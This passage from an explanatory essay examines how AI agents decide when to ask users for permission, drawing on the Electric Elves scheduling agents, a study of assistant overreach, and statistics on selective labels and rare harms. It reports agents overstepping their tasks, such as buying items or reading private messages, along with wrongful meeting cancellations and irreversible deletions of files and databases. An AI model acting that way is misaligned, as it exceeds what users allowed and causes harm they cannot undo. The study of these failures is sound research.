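Scerri and colleagues calculated values for their own office that follow a similar pattern. For a small meeting with the user in the office, acting alone was worth 14.8, asking and then acting 41.9, and waiting indefinitely −277. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first was worth no more than acting alone, and adding a delay halved the value. They assumed that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, which makes indefinite waiting look especially bad.

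They also proved that no strategy is best in every situation, and that an agent should eventually take back control if, at some point, the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the difference in quality between the user's decision and its own. If waiting costs don't accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, that point may never come, and an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting. In the case they worked through, a delay helps most when the chance of a reply is neither high nor low, because a user who is about to answer doesn't need the extra time and one who can't be reached won't use it.

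### The planner

Friday could not work out a single strategy in advance because users moved around, which changed the chance that they would reply. The team therefore used a Markov decision process, a standard model for planning under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. An algorithm works back from later states to earlier ones and finds the action in each state with the highest expected total reward from that point on. The resulting list of actions, one for every state, is called a policy.

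For each meeting, the model had about 2,800 states, which combined facts such as the time until the meeting, the user's location, any reply so far and whether the meeting had already moved. Friday could ask, wait, delay the meeting by various lengths of time, cancel it, or announce that the user would or would not attend. The reward function put numbers on the following:

- the value of the meeting taking place, and of the user being there
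- the cost of keeping the other attendees waiting
- the cost of rescheduling, which depended on things like the number of attendees and became prohibitive at the fourth change
- the cost of contacting the user, which was higher for a mobile phone than for a dialog box

Chalupsky and colleagues describe one policy that came out of this. If the user has not arrived five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks what to do. If the user still isn't there when the meeting should start, Friday waits. Five minutes later, it delays the meeting by 15 minutes on its own.

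The planner deals with each of the earlier failures through a penalty or an extra option. A wrong cancellation carries a large penalty, so Friday asks before cancelling. One long delay carries a smaller penalty than a string of short ones. When a user doesn't answer, Friday can put off the decision instead of making a risky guess.

Chalupsky and colleagues mention that the new planner could still learn some of its probabilities, such as the chance that a user would arrive on time. People supplied the costs, as in Horvitz and Paek's telephone system. Like that system, the planner treats any answer as correct, so it allows for people who don't answer but not for people who approve without thinking.

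### Rules that users could add

Some users wanted more say over when Friday asked them. Few people can express such wishes as rewards and probabilities, so the team built a tool for entering constraints. A user could forbid or require certain actions or situations. Some users prohibited Friday from moving meetings into their lunch hour, and others required it to ask them under certain conditions. For example, a user who knew that she always answered when she was in her office at meeting time could forbid Friday to act alone then.

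The planner ranks these constraints above the reward. It first avoids anything forbidden, then satisfies as many requirements as it can, and only then compares expected utilities. It also works backwards from prohibitions, forbidding any action that has any chance of leading to a forbidden situation. Scerri and colleagues proved that a policy computed this way never violates a prohibition if the planner's check finds the starting state safe. The guarantee depends on the model, though, so a harmful event the model leaves out can still happen.

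For a costly case, a constraint has a practical advantage over a penalty, because the user doesn't have to say how many interruptions would be as bad as a cancelled meeting. It is also much quicker than learning, since a single entry takes effect at once. But constraints alone don't determine a full policy. The researchers merged ten constraints from all their users, more than any single user had been able or willing to write. These eliminated 1,180 of the 2,760 states in the model they tested, but still left Friday a choice of about 2.5 actions on average in each remaining state.

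### Seven months of use

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000. Scerri and colleagues report that it monitored nearly 700 meetings and that, for most users, about half were delayed or cancelled. Friday usually made at least half of those delays without asking. Chalupsky and colleagues report different totals for a system with nine users. It monitored 1,128 meetings, of which 285 were rescheduled, 230 automatically and 55 by hand. Neither paper explains the difference, but in both accounts Friday rescheduled many meetings on its own and people still stepped in often.

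Over this period the agents never repeated any of the four failures. Their mistakes were typically to ask the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Group members almost stopped emailing to say they would be late.

One part of the system turned out not to need a planner. Friday agents chose speakers for research meetings by auction, and somebody had to decide when to stop accepting bids. The costs and the pattern of bids hardly changed between auctions, so Scerri and colleagues replaced the planning code with three lines that implemented a fixed ask-then-act strategy. On the logs of three past auctions, both versions stopped at roughly the same time. The researchers concluded that C4.5 might also do well in such a setting with little training data. C4.5 is weak when the stakes or the chance of a reply vary a lot between decisions.

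### How strong the evidence is

The four failures are individual incidents, and nobody tested the two systems on the same meetings. Scerri and colleagues do not report how many decisions the trees made before the team retired them, so there is no failure rate to compare with the planner's. The planner ran for several months without repeating these failures, which is encouraging but is weak evidence about a mistake that might happen once in several years.

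The new system also added explicit costs, planning over several steps, more ways to delay and, later, users' constraints, any of which could account for part of the improvement. A fairer test of imitation would have kept the decision trees, given the serious errors more weight in training and replaced the time-out with a short delay. Those changes might have prevented three of the four failures. Preventing the fourth, the repeated delays, would probably have taken a further change, such as adding a feature that counted them.

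Scerri and colleagues grant that C4.5 might eventually have learned to balance the costs and handle the special cases, given "a very large amount of training data". More examples of meetings with directors would have helped with the first cancellation, but not with a five-minute limit on a question that takes people two days to answer. A group of ten researchers also produces few examples of meetings where a mistake does serious harm.

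The planner depends on weights that its designers set by hand. They gave wrong cancellations a large penalty after watching Friday cancel the wrong meetings, so the planner's success on those cases is partly due to hindsight. To test how much the exact numbers mattered, they varied three of the main weights and counted how often the resulting policies asked the user. Small changes made little difference near the values they had chosen but could alter the policy sharply elsewhere, especially when they varied the value of holding a meeting without the user.

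In these experiments, the number of states in which Friday asked unexpectedly rose and then fell as the penalty for rescheduling increased. Friday can reschedule without asking when the penalty is low and rule it out when the penalty is very high, so it needs the user's judgment mainly in between. Under the one-step rule, greater harm always makes asking more worthwhile, because the only alternative is to go ahead. An agent that can also choose a safe action may need to ask less as the stakes rise.

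The planner's reward function had no term for users' privacy or for how the agents changed their behavior. In *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) draw lessons about privacy and office social norms as well as adjustable autonomy. Some of these problems were already visible in 2002. Users felt that they had less privacy when a web page continually showed where they were, and they worried about the credit card numbers that Friday used to order lunch. Some began arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided that they were late and delayed the meeting. The old dialog box could not have recorded these effects either, since it only let users specify what to do about a meeting and whether the agent should ask next time.

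## What a record of approvals leaves out

Friday's dialog box asked users what to do about a meeting and whether to check with them next time. Most current agents ask only for permission to act. The argument against imitation assumes that a log of these answers leaves out the costs an agent needs to know to decide well when to ask. Whether that is true depends first on what people mean when they tap "Allow".

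### Three meanings of one tap

Suppose Muse asks Robb whether it may send his address to a buyer, and he taps "Allow". He is giving permission for this message. He may also want Muse to ask again before the next one, or to stop asking. And he may have a view of the stakes, for instance that little can go wrong.

A user's answer to a request often doesn't show whether she wants to be asked next time or how dangerous she thinks the action is. She may approve a bank transfer to her landlord, but want to be asked about every future transfer and consider transfers the most dangerous thing her assistant does. She may also refuse a newsletter, never want to hear about newsletters again, and consider them trivial. Her log will contain "approved" for the transfer and "refused" for the newsletter, so a model trained on it would learn to make transfers without asking and to interrupt her about newsletters.

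Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, shows how much people's answers can differ from one moment to the next. In the study, 113 US residents who did not work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day, which included sorting an inbox and getting to the airport. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

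All participants began by answering eight questions about example actions, saying whether the assistant should do each one automatically, ask first or never do it. They then used one of three designs:

- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people had an automated reviewer. A language model let eight actions through and passed ten to the user, including all seven that overreached.
- 35 people first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

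People who had set their own rules were the least protected. They blocked about 40% of the overreach, compared with 54% under automated review and 60% when users decided on every action. After statistical adjustment, the gap between standing rules and deciding every time was 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap between standing rules and automated review was less certain and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

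The rules themselves allowed little overreach. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most of the overreach led to prompts. They then approved 133 of those 199 prompts. The other 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group ran automatically.

It is unclear why these users approved 67% of prompts for overreach, when the other groups approved 40% and 46%. This may be partly because the most suspicious people had already chosen "never" and so saw no prompt. But that can't fully explain the difference, because 60% of this group's overreaching actions ran, with or without a prompt, compared with 40% among people who decided every time.

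Conflicting answers from the same person are the most troubling cases for a developer who wants to train an asking policy. In 56 cases, a participant said "never" to an example action, later chose "ask" for its category, and then received a prompt for the matching action. The participant approved it in 24 of those cases. About half of the group did this at least once, in a session that took around 11 minutes. A model would learn to block these 24 actions if trained on the opening questions, ask about them if trained on the standing rules, and go ahead if trained on the prompts.

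The prompts also contain almost nothing about the stakes. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, exactly 12 approved each of these four: adding $12 of travel insurance, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading recent bank transactions and reading private messages. Unwanted insurance wastes $12, but a deleted timesheet can't be recovered, and nobody can reliably make an assistant's maker forget a private message. A model given only the approval rates would have no reason to treat the four differently. The standing rules help little more, since "ask" was the most common choice in every category.

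Yan's participants watched a simulation and couldn't lose money or privacy, so real users may be more careful. Yan also added people to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, although the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, without them. More importantly, overreach here means going beyond the task, which isn't always harmful. All 31 people in the standing-rules group who received a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm a flight approved it, and they were probably right to. The experiment is therefore good evidence that permissions, standing wishes and earlier preferences differ, but it can't show which of them was the mistake.

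### Outcomes that nobody sees

If a log recorded what happened after each approval, a developer could assess the stakes without knowing the user's view of them. For example, if 3 in 1,000 messages containing an address had led a stranger to turn up there, the developer could estimate the risk from that rate.

However, a refused action has no outcome to record, and an approved action's outcome often occurs where the software can't observe it. Muse's copy of the message with Robb's address would look like any other delivered message, because the harm took place later, at his house. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) also points out that approving actions one at a time misses forbidden results that several permitted actions produce together. A reviewer can find such a result in the full log only by piecing the entries together. Friday's fifty short delays were a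 harmless version of this.

A policy for when to ask permission has to compare what happens if the agent goes ahead with what happens if it doesn't. For any single request, at least one of these is a counterfactual outcome, meaning the harm or benefit that would have followed from the choice nobody made.

Statisticians have met a version of this problem in courts and banks. A judge finds out whether a defendant commits another crime on bail only if she grants bail. In 2017, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues used the name "selective labels" for data in which an outcome is visible only when a person has made one of the possible decisions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. D'Amour could check whether the borrower had repaid when loan officers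 had approved a loan that the company's model would have refused, but not when they had refused a loan that the model would have approved, because that loan was never made.

A permission log is lopsided in the same way, even if it carefully records outcomes. A developer can use it to check whether a more cautious agent would have prevented the harms that occurred, but not whether the kinds of action that users refuse would be safe.

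Training on the visible outcomes doesn't solve this. As De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, the model then estimates how often harm follows among the cases people approved, while the developer wants to know how often it would follow among all cases. Suppose an assistant asks 200 times whether it may send out an address. The user approves 100 messages to friends, one of which leads to trouble, and refuses 100 to strangers, 20 of which would have led to trouble. If the log doesn't show who is a friend, a model trained on the outcomes will estimate the risk of sending an address at 1%, although the true risk across all 200 messages is 10.5%.

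### Two worlds with the same log

A log can be compatible with opposite policies. In an invented example, an assistant asks permission to publish each of 1,000 documents. The user approves 950, all of which turn out to be harmless, and refuses 50. The log lists each document's type, size and folder, but none of these helps predict which documents the user will refuse.

In one world, the 50 documents are untidy drafts, and publishing one would annoy the user as much as five interruptions. In the other, they contain customers' bank details, and publishing one would be as bad as 5,000 interruptions. The user recognises the harmful documents perfectly in both worlds. The total losses, measured in interruptions, are:

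| | Never ask | Always ask |
|---|---|---|
| The refused documents are drafts | **250** | 1,000 |
| The refused documents contain bank details | 250,000 | **1,000** |

The assistant should never ask in the first world and always ask in the second, but the two logs are identical, including the outcomes of the approved documents. Any program that takes only the log as input will therefore produce the same policy in both worlds and choose badly in at least one, no matter how many entries the log has.

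A developer who didn't know which world this was would be sensible to make the assistant ask, because the loss from needless questions is at most 750 interruptions, while the loss from wrongly not asking could be equivalent to 249,000. But this reasoning depends on knowing that documents sometimes contain bank details, and the developer didn't learn that from the log.

The example holds only if nothing in the log distinguishes the 50 documents from the rest and the user is never unsure about a document.

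### Filling in the missing outcomes

Researchers who study bail, lending and medicine have several ways to estimate unobserved outcomes, but each depends on an assumption that is hard to check.

One method compares decision-makers who differ in strictness. Courts often assign defendants to judges more or less at random, so a defendant whom a strict judge keeps in jail resembles others whom a lenient judge released. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, show when this is enough to recover the missing outcomes. Suppose a company sends its agent's requests at random to one of two employees. The strict one approves 60% of the requests she receives, and the harmful requests she approves make up 1% of all those she receives. For the lenient one, the figures are 80% and 5%. The lenient employee approves an extra 20 percentage points of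 requests, and harmful approvals rise by 4 points, which suggests that one in five of the extra requests was harmful.

The company can conclude that one in five of *all* such requests would be harmful only if, among requests with the same recorded features, the gap in leniency is unrelated to how dangerous a request is. This seems unlikely, because two reviewers will probably agree about requests that are plainly safe or plainly dangerous and disagree about those in between. Chen and colleagues consider the assumptions needed for an exact answer too strong. Their method also requires every kind of request to have some chance of approval. A personal assistant usually can't compare reviewers at all, because it has one user and no second reviewer. Pooling many users' logs doesn't amount to randomly assigning requests to reviewers, since the users' requests concern different homes, files and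 acquaintances.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using agreement among experts instead, for cases that nobody ever approves. Murder suspects in New Hampshire, for example, may be ineligible for bail, so even lenient judges may have no records of what happens when such suspects are released. The method trains a model to predict the experts' decisions and finds the cases that experts almost never approve. It then assumes the experts were right about those cases and adds their judgements to the training data as if they were outcomes.

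They tried this on records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first report about each of 47,305 children. The county learned whether a child later went into care only if a call worker had decided to investigate. The extra data made little difference to measured performance, because the model could confidently predict that workers would dismiss only a few of the reports. The researchers then altered the data so that workers confidently and correctly dismissed many more. A model trained only on visible outcomes then predicted poorly for the dismissed reports, and adding the extra data corrected its predictions.

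The weak point is the assumption that agreement means correctness. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, a fuller version of the work, that experts may agree because they share a false belief or a bias, and that the observed data alone can't rule this out. The assumption is more plausible for trained call workers than for people tapping through prompts on a phone, who may give the same answer only because they aren't reading the prompts.

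One can also ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients who had been unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered, usually because doctors had withdrawn life support or another fatal condition had intervened. Three to five experts reviewed each of these patients and estimated the chance of recovery if treatment had continued.

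The researchers compared a model trained only on patients with known outcomes with another whose training also pushed it strongly towards the experts' estimates. Both ranked the patients with known outcomes almost equally well, scoring 0.882 and 0.884 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, so a hospital that judged the models by those rankings would have thought them interchangeable. But on the other patients, the first model's predictions differed from the experts' average by 41 percentage points, and the second model's by only 5.

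However, the second model's probabilities were much less accurate than the first's for patients with known outcomes, because training had lowered almost everyone's predicted chance of recovery. The experts' estimates are also guesses that can never be checked. Still, this approach could suit a permission log. A security specialist could review a sample of refused requests and estimate both the chance of harm and how bad it would have been. This would take time, but much less than reviewing every request.

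A more cautious approach is to calculate a range instead of a single figure. D'Amour explains that the uncertainty comes from cases that people refused and the new system would let through. At one end of the range, none of these cases end badly, and at the other, all of them do. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that ranges can be enough to act on. Even with no assumption about how people chose which cases to let through, the data sometimes prove that an existing algorithm is worse than some alternative, whatever the missing outcomes were. To get a single figure, they have to assume that cases with the same recorded features carry the same average risk whether people let them through or refused them, which is not true of the messages to friends and strangers.

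Ranges are least useful when a mistake could do great harm. If an assistant stopped asking in the world with the bank details, the harm from the 50 refused documents could be anywhere from zero to the equivalent of 250,000 interruptions. Each unknown outcome widens the range by the full harm that case could cause, so a few refusals are enough to make the range useless.

The most direct remedy is to allow some refused actions and observe the results. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, considers a lender that learns about a group of applicants by lending to some of them. The lender should be more lenient at first, when it learns more from each loan, and become stricter as results come in. This is reasonable for a bank, which can absorb some bad loans, but users would not let an assistant publish their bank details to find out how much harm it causes.

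Even knowing every missing outcome might not be enough. Suppose a developer learned that all 50 refused documents would have caused harm, and added "harmful" to each entry. The two logs would still be identical, and the best policies would still be opposite. These methods mainly help to estimate p, the probability of harm. They give L, the size of the harm, only if someone measures or estimates that too, and the measure may be poor. For example, the model used in Allegheny County predicted whether a child would go into care. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that such a model missed some children whom call workers treated as high-risk, because a child can be in danger without needing to leave home.

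### Reading costs from choices

An economist would reply that users' choices already reveal how serious they think each harm would be. A user who refuses an action at the slightest risk must think the harm very serious, and one who approves it despite a large risk must not. On this view, a developer only needs to infer those judgments from the decisions in the log.

Laidlaw and Russell (2021) analyse this approach, known as inverse decision theory, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. They consider a person who repeatedly makes a yes-or-no decision without being sure which answer is right. If she wants to minimise her average loss, she will say yes only when the probability that yes is right is above a certain threshold, which depends only on how bad she thinks each kind of mistake is.

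Suppose a user approves actions when the risk of harm is below 2% and refuses them when it is higher. Write H for the harm, and B for what she loses by refusing an action that would have been fine, such as a missed sale. At exactly 2% she is indifferent, so the average losses from approving and refusing must be equal:

0.02 × H = 0.98 × B, so H = 49 × B

She regards the harm as about 50 times as bad as a needless refusal, although she has never said so and may never have thought about it. The calculation is the same as for the man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, except that nobody has to ask her for the number.

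A real log would not contain a decision at exactly 2%. If she approved everything up to a risk of 1.5% and refused everything at 2.5% or above, the ratio would be between 39 and 66. This gives only a rough value of L, but that is often enough.

This also shows that the example of the two worlds was a special case. Its user always knew which documents were harmful, and Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can recover a person's trade-off from decisions made with certainty, however many there are. Everyone refuses to publish a document that is sure to do harm, whether the harm is mild or terrible. When users are unsure, their refusals depend on how bad the harm would be. If a needless refusal is as bad as one interruption, an unsure user would refuse drafts only when the risk of harm was above 17%, but possible bank details when it was above 0.02%, so the two logs would no longer match.

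The approach also doesn't rely on people's answers to abstract questions, which may differ from what they do. A developer can estimate a separate ratio for each kind of action, such as payments or messages. And the user doesn't have to decide perfectly. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of an emergency doctor who is too busy to look at anything except blood pressure and heart rate. Her decisions are worse than they could be, but an observer can still infer how she weighs the two kinds of mistake, even without knowing in advance which measurements she ignores, though this takes more decisions and some further mathematical conditions. A computer could then apply her priorities to all of the measurements and make better decisions than she did. An agent could do the same by inferring from the log how a user weighs the two kinds of mistake and using that in the cost rule. This would be a good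 use of the log, but it wouldn't be imitation, because the agent would sometimes deliberately depart from what the user would have chosen.

### What the inference needs

The figure of 49 measures the harm relative to a needless refusal, but the asking policy uses L, which measures the harm relative to an interruption. If a needless refusal is as bad as 20 interruptions, L is 49 × 20 = 980. The user's answers can't show how many interruptions a needless refusal is worth, because the assistant has already interrupted her by the time she approves or refuses.

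The method also needs enough decisions close to the point where she changes her mind. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number required depends on how common such decisions are. Locating a 2% threshold to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes at most about 3.7/p decisions, where p is the share of requests in the half-point band on each side of the threshold. That is about 3,700 decisions if p is one in 1,000, and about 370,000 if p is one in 100,000. They also prove that no other method can do much better in general. For very serious harms the threshold is tiny, so the developer has to locate it much more precisely, using requests that few users ever see.

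More seriously, the calculation requires knowing the risk as the user saw it. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the user and the observer both know the true probabilities, and they acknowledge that this is rarely so in practice. Suppose a man approves a message that has a 5% risk of harm. If he knew the risk, he must consider the harm less than 19 times as bad as a needless refusal. But if he thought the risk was 0.1%, he could consider the harm 500 times as bad and still approve. The log contains his approval either way. An agent that inferred the limit of 19 would stop asking him about the messages he most wants to block. Robb's choice of "Allow Always" is ambiguous in the same way.

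The method also requires that people try, at least roughly, to minimise their average loss. Laidlaw and Russell note that real people may not weigh risks this way, and they leave those cases to later work. If someone approves requests out of habit, without weighing the risks, the method would infer from their approvals that they are indifferent to harm.

A developer can't solve this problem by learning both the user's costs and the user's mistakes from the log, because behaviour alone can't separate the two. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions, and for any pattern of behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would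 produce that behaviour from those wants.

Take a user who approves every message containing an address. These explanations all fit:

- She thinks the harm is small and is choosing sensibly.
- She thinks the harm is serious but taps "Allow" without reading.
- She would like strangers to turn up at her door, and approves for that reason.
- She has no preferences at all and always taps the same button.

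More observations of the same kind won't show which explanation of the person's choices is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict everything the person will do, and the explanations still fit equally well.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several theories fit the same data, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and they show that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. Another is that she is perfectly irrational and wants the exact opposite. They also argue, informally and without proof, that a realistic account of her wants and biases is probably longer than either, because it has to describe how strong each bias is and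 when it operates.

This result applies only when an observer assumes nothing beyond the behaviour itself, and people interpret each other successfully every day by assuming a great deal. Armstrong and Mindermann call their finding "no reason for despair" and hope that a few assumptions about what people want, or how they go wrong, will let an observer infer the rest. The result doesn't contradict Laidlaw and Russell, who assume that the emergency doctor overlooks some measurements but otherwise decides well. For everyday requests, it is probably enough to assume that users mostly know what they're doing, and they will soon complain if that assumption is wrong.

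It is much less safe for a costly case. On 24 occasions, Yan's participants approved something to which they had earlier said "never". A developer could treat these approvals as lapses, reasoning that people think more clearly before they are in the middle of a task, and conclude that the users consider the harm serious. The developer could also treat the earlier answers as the mistake, since it is easy to object to something in the abstract and find it harmless in context, and conclude that the users don't consider the harm serious. The record of their choices doesn't show which reading is right.

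An approval log contains evidence about how much harm an action could do, but a developer can interpret that evidence only by assuming something about how users decide. That assumption is weakest for risks that users rarely meet and may not notice.

Collecting better evidence would be easier than making cleverer inferences from the taps. An assistant could occasionally ask after a refusal how bad the action would have been, and could check a few days after an approval whether anything had gone wrong. Yan suggests using repeated approvals to propose a narrower rule, which the user would then confirm. For example, the assistant might be allowed to message one recipient freely but still have to ask about new ones. Under such a rule, Muse could have answered Robb's regular contacts on its own but would have had to ask him before writing to a stranger about the keyboard.

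## Too few examples of the cases that matter

Even a log that recorded how much harm each action did might contain too few harmful requests to learn from. The number depends on the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, the base rate was one in 1,000, so a model had only ten harmful requests to learn from.

### How training neglects rare cases

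Machine learning researchers call this class imbalance, because examples with one label far outnumber those with the other. The 50% threshold causes part of the problem, and a developer can replace it. But imbalance also affects what a model learns before anyone applies a threshold.

Plain imitation counts every mistake equally, so training favours whatever corrects the most mistakes. Suppose a decision tree has room for one more test. Checking who sent a message would correct 40 mistakes about newsletters, while checking for a home address would correct six mistakes in high-stakes cases, so the training program adds the sender test. A bigger tree doesn't necessarily help. Most training programs penalise complicated models because a pattern that appears in only a few entries is often a coincidence, and a rule about addresses based on three refusals looks just like a coincidence. The MIT calendar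 agent had a similar weakness, since four approvals among its five nearest situations would usually outvote a single refusal.

A developer who looks only at overall accuracy may not notice that a model misses the rare harmful requests. Suppose a test of 10,000 requests includes ten harmful ones, and two models each get 2% of the harmless requests wrong. If one model catches all ten harmful requests and the other catches none, the first makes about 200 errors and the second about 210. Such totals typically vary by about 14 through chance, so the worse model could easily get the better score. A smaller test may miss the problem entirely, since at the same rate 37% of random samples of 1,000 requests would contain no harmful ones.

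It is better to measure the catch rate separately from the false-block rate, the share of acceptable actions that the model refuses. But a catch rate based on only a few costly cases is unreliable. If a model catches nine out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate is about 55% to almost 100%. If it catches 45 out of 50, the interval narrows to 78% to 97%.

### Collecting 50 examples

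Fifty costly cases is a modest target. A traditional rule of thumb in medical statistics asks for ten examples of the rarer outcome per feature, so 50 would support a model with only five features. The MIT calendar agent had 32. If each user makes 20 requests a day, collecting 50 costly cases takes this long on average:

| Base rate | Requests needed | One user | A million users |
|---|---|---|---|
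| 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 | 7 years | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500,000 | 68 years | 36 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5,000,000 | 685 years | 6 hours |

One person's log therefore holds too few costly cases. A large company that pools its users' logs could collect 50 examples within hours, but someone would still have to find them among millions of entries. Pooling also blurs the differences between users. Unlike Robb, a shopkeeper wants everyone to have her address, so a model trained on both their logs needs information about which kind of user it is serving.

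### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A user whose assistant has never done harm may conclude that it is safe to stop checking. The strength of that evidence depends on how many requests the assistant has handled. If each request has probability p of causing harm, independently of the others, the chance of no harm in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. So after n requests without harm, the upper 95% bound on p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

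After 2,000 harmless requests, the risk per request could still be as high as 0.15%. In the earlier example, asking was worthwhile above a risk of 1/5,000, so it would take 15,000 harmless requests to show that the agent could stop asking. More generally, if the reviewer is perfect and the harm is as bad as L interruptions, it takes about 3 × L harmless requests. At 20 requests a day, that is about two years when L is 5,000 and 20 years when L is 50,000.

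This standard may be too strict, because the cost rule uses the average risk rather than the highest plausible one. If every value of p is treated as equally likely at the start, the average risk after n harmless requests is 1/(n + 2), so about 5,000 harmless requests would be enough. A developer with good reason to expect a low risk could stop even sooner, but that reason would have to come from outside the log. These figures assume that future requests will resemble past ones and that somebody would have noticed any harm.

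### Repairs for rare events

Besides lowering the threshold, a developer can reweight the training examples, as Elkan described, or oversample, which means repeating the rare ones. Changing the mix of examples inflates the model's probabilities, so a developer who wants the true risk has to convert them back. The political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng, who studied rare events such as wars, describe a correction for logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes:

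true odds = model's odds × [t/(1 − t)] ÷ [s/(1 − s)]

Here t is the real-world base rate and s is the share of rare examples in the training data. Suppose a log has a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and the developer trains on those 1,000 and 1,000 harmless ones. The correction then divides the odds by 999. A request the model rates at 90%, or nine to one, has a true risk of about 0.9%, and one it rates at 10% has a true risk of about 0.011%. These are the risks of the suspicious and routine groups in the earlier example. The 0.02% threshold corresponds to a model score of about 17%.

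In small samples with few events, logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of those events, which would make an agent ask permission too seldom. King and Zeng's second correction raises the estimates.

These repairs are worth making, but they don't add any information. Copying ten harmful requests a thousand times gives a model 10,000 entries about the same ten incidents, with the same coincidences. Suppose the log also records 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no facts about each request, each true half the time. On average, about one of these facts will be true of all ten harmful requests, since 1,000/2¹⁰ is roughly 1. A model could learn to treat requests without it as safe and stop asking permission for about half of all requests. Giving the ten requests more weight would reinforce the mistake. With 50 different harmful requests, the chance of such a coincidence is less than one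 in a trillion.

### Dangers that aren't in the log

Costly cases also come in many kinds. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which analyses 2,518 runs by AI agents, reports that 75% of the unsafe actions it identified were irreversible. The most common kinds were overwriting files (19 cases), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13), all well short of 50 examples.

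A log can contain many costly cases and still be missing many kinds of them. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated kinds of costly case, and each comes up once in a million requests on average. A log of a million requests will hold about 1,000 costly cases. But each kind has a 37% chance of not appearing in the log, so more than a third of future costly cases will be of a kind it doesn't contain. Oversampling and weighting can't help with those, because the log has no examples of them to copy or weight.

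A developer can estimate this gap by counting the kinds of costly cases that have occurred exactly once and dividing by the total number of costly cases, a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised. In this example, about 368 kinds would have occurred once, which gives the right answer of 37%. Someone has to sort the cases into kinds first, and the estimate depends on how finely they do it.

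Different kinds of harm are related in practice, so a model that has learned to be careful about deleting files may also be careful about deleting photos. A language model's training text also describes many dangers that no user has ever encountered. This knowledge could help a great deal, but it comes from the model's earlier training, not from the user's past choices.

The agent's own mistakes can also take it into situations that the log doesn't cover. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, summarise a result by Ross and Bagnell about this. Suppose an imitator makes mistakes at a rate of ε per step in situations that the person it copies would normally reach. Over a task of T steps, it can make as many as T² × ε mistakes, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations where it makes more. If mistakes didn't compound in this way, it would make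 about T × ε. With an error rate of 0.1% and 20 steps, that is up to 0.4 mistakes per task instead of 0.02.

### The worst runs of an imitator

Some imitation methods are designed to avoid this build-up of errors by learning from whole runs instead of single steps. In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) tested the leading method of the time, generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains two models against each other. One model acts, the other learns to distinguish its actions from the expert's, and the first improves until the second can no longer tell them apart.

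On five simulated robot tasks, they compared this imitator with the expert program it had copied. For each task, they averaged the results of the worst tenth of 50 runs. The imitator did worse than the expert by this measure on four tasks. When the task was to reach a target, its worst runs had an average penalty of 13.25, compared with 6.34 for the expert. When it controlled a humanoid robot, its worst runs averaged about 1,300 points, compared with 4,590 for the expert. On the fifth task, which used a two-legged walker, the imitator's worst runs were better than the expert's.

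Santara and colleagues then changed the training to penalise the worst runs more heavily, counting a run as worse the less it resembled the expert's behaviour. This improved the worst runs in all five tasks, and in three of them the new imitator beat the expert. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) follows up on this work and argues that an imitator needs an adjustment of this kind to match the expert's worst outcomes as well as its average.

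This evidence is old and comes from small simulated robots, and the worst tenth of 50 runs is only five runs. But it shows that copying an expert's usual behaviour can fail to reproduce the expert's care in avoiding disasters. The repair would be hard to use for a personal assistant, because the assistant would have to try things out during training, either in a realistic simulation of strangers and bank accounts or on real ones.

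### Letting the agent choose its questions

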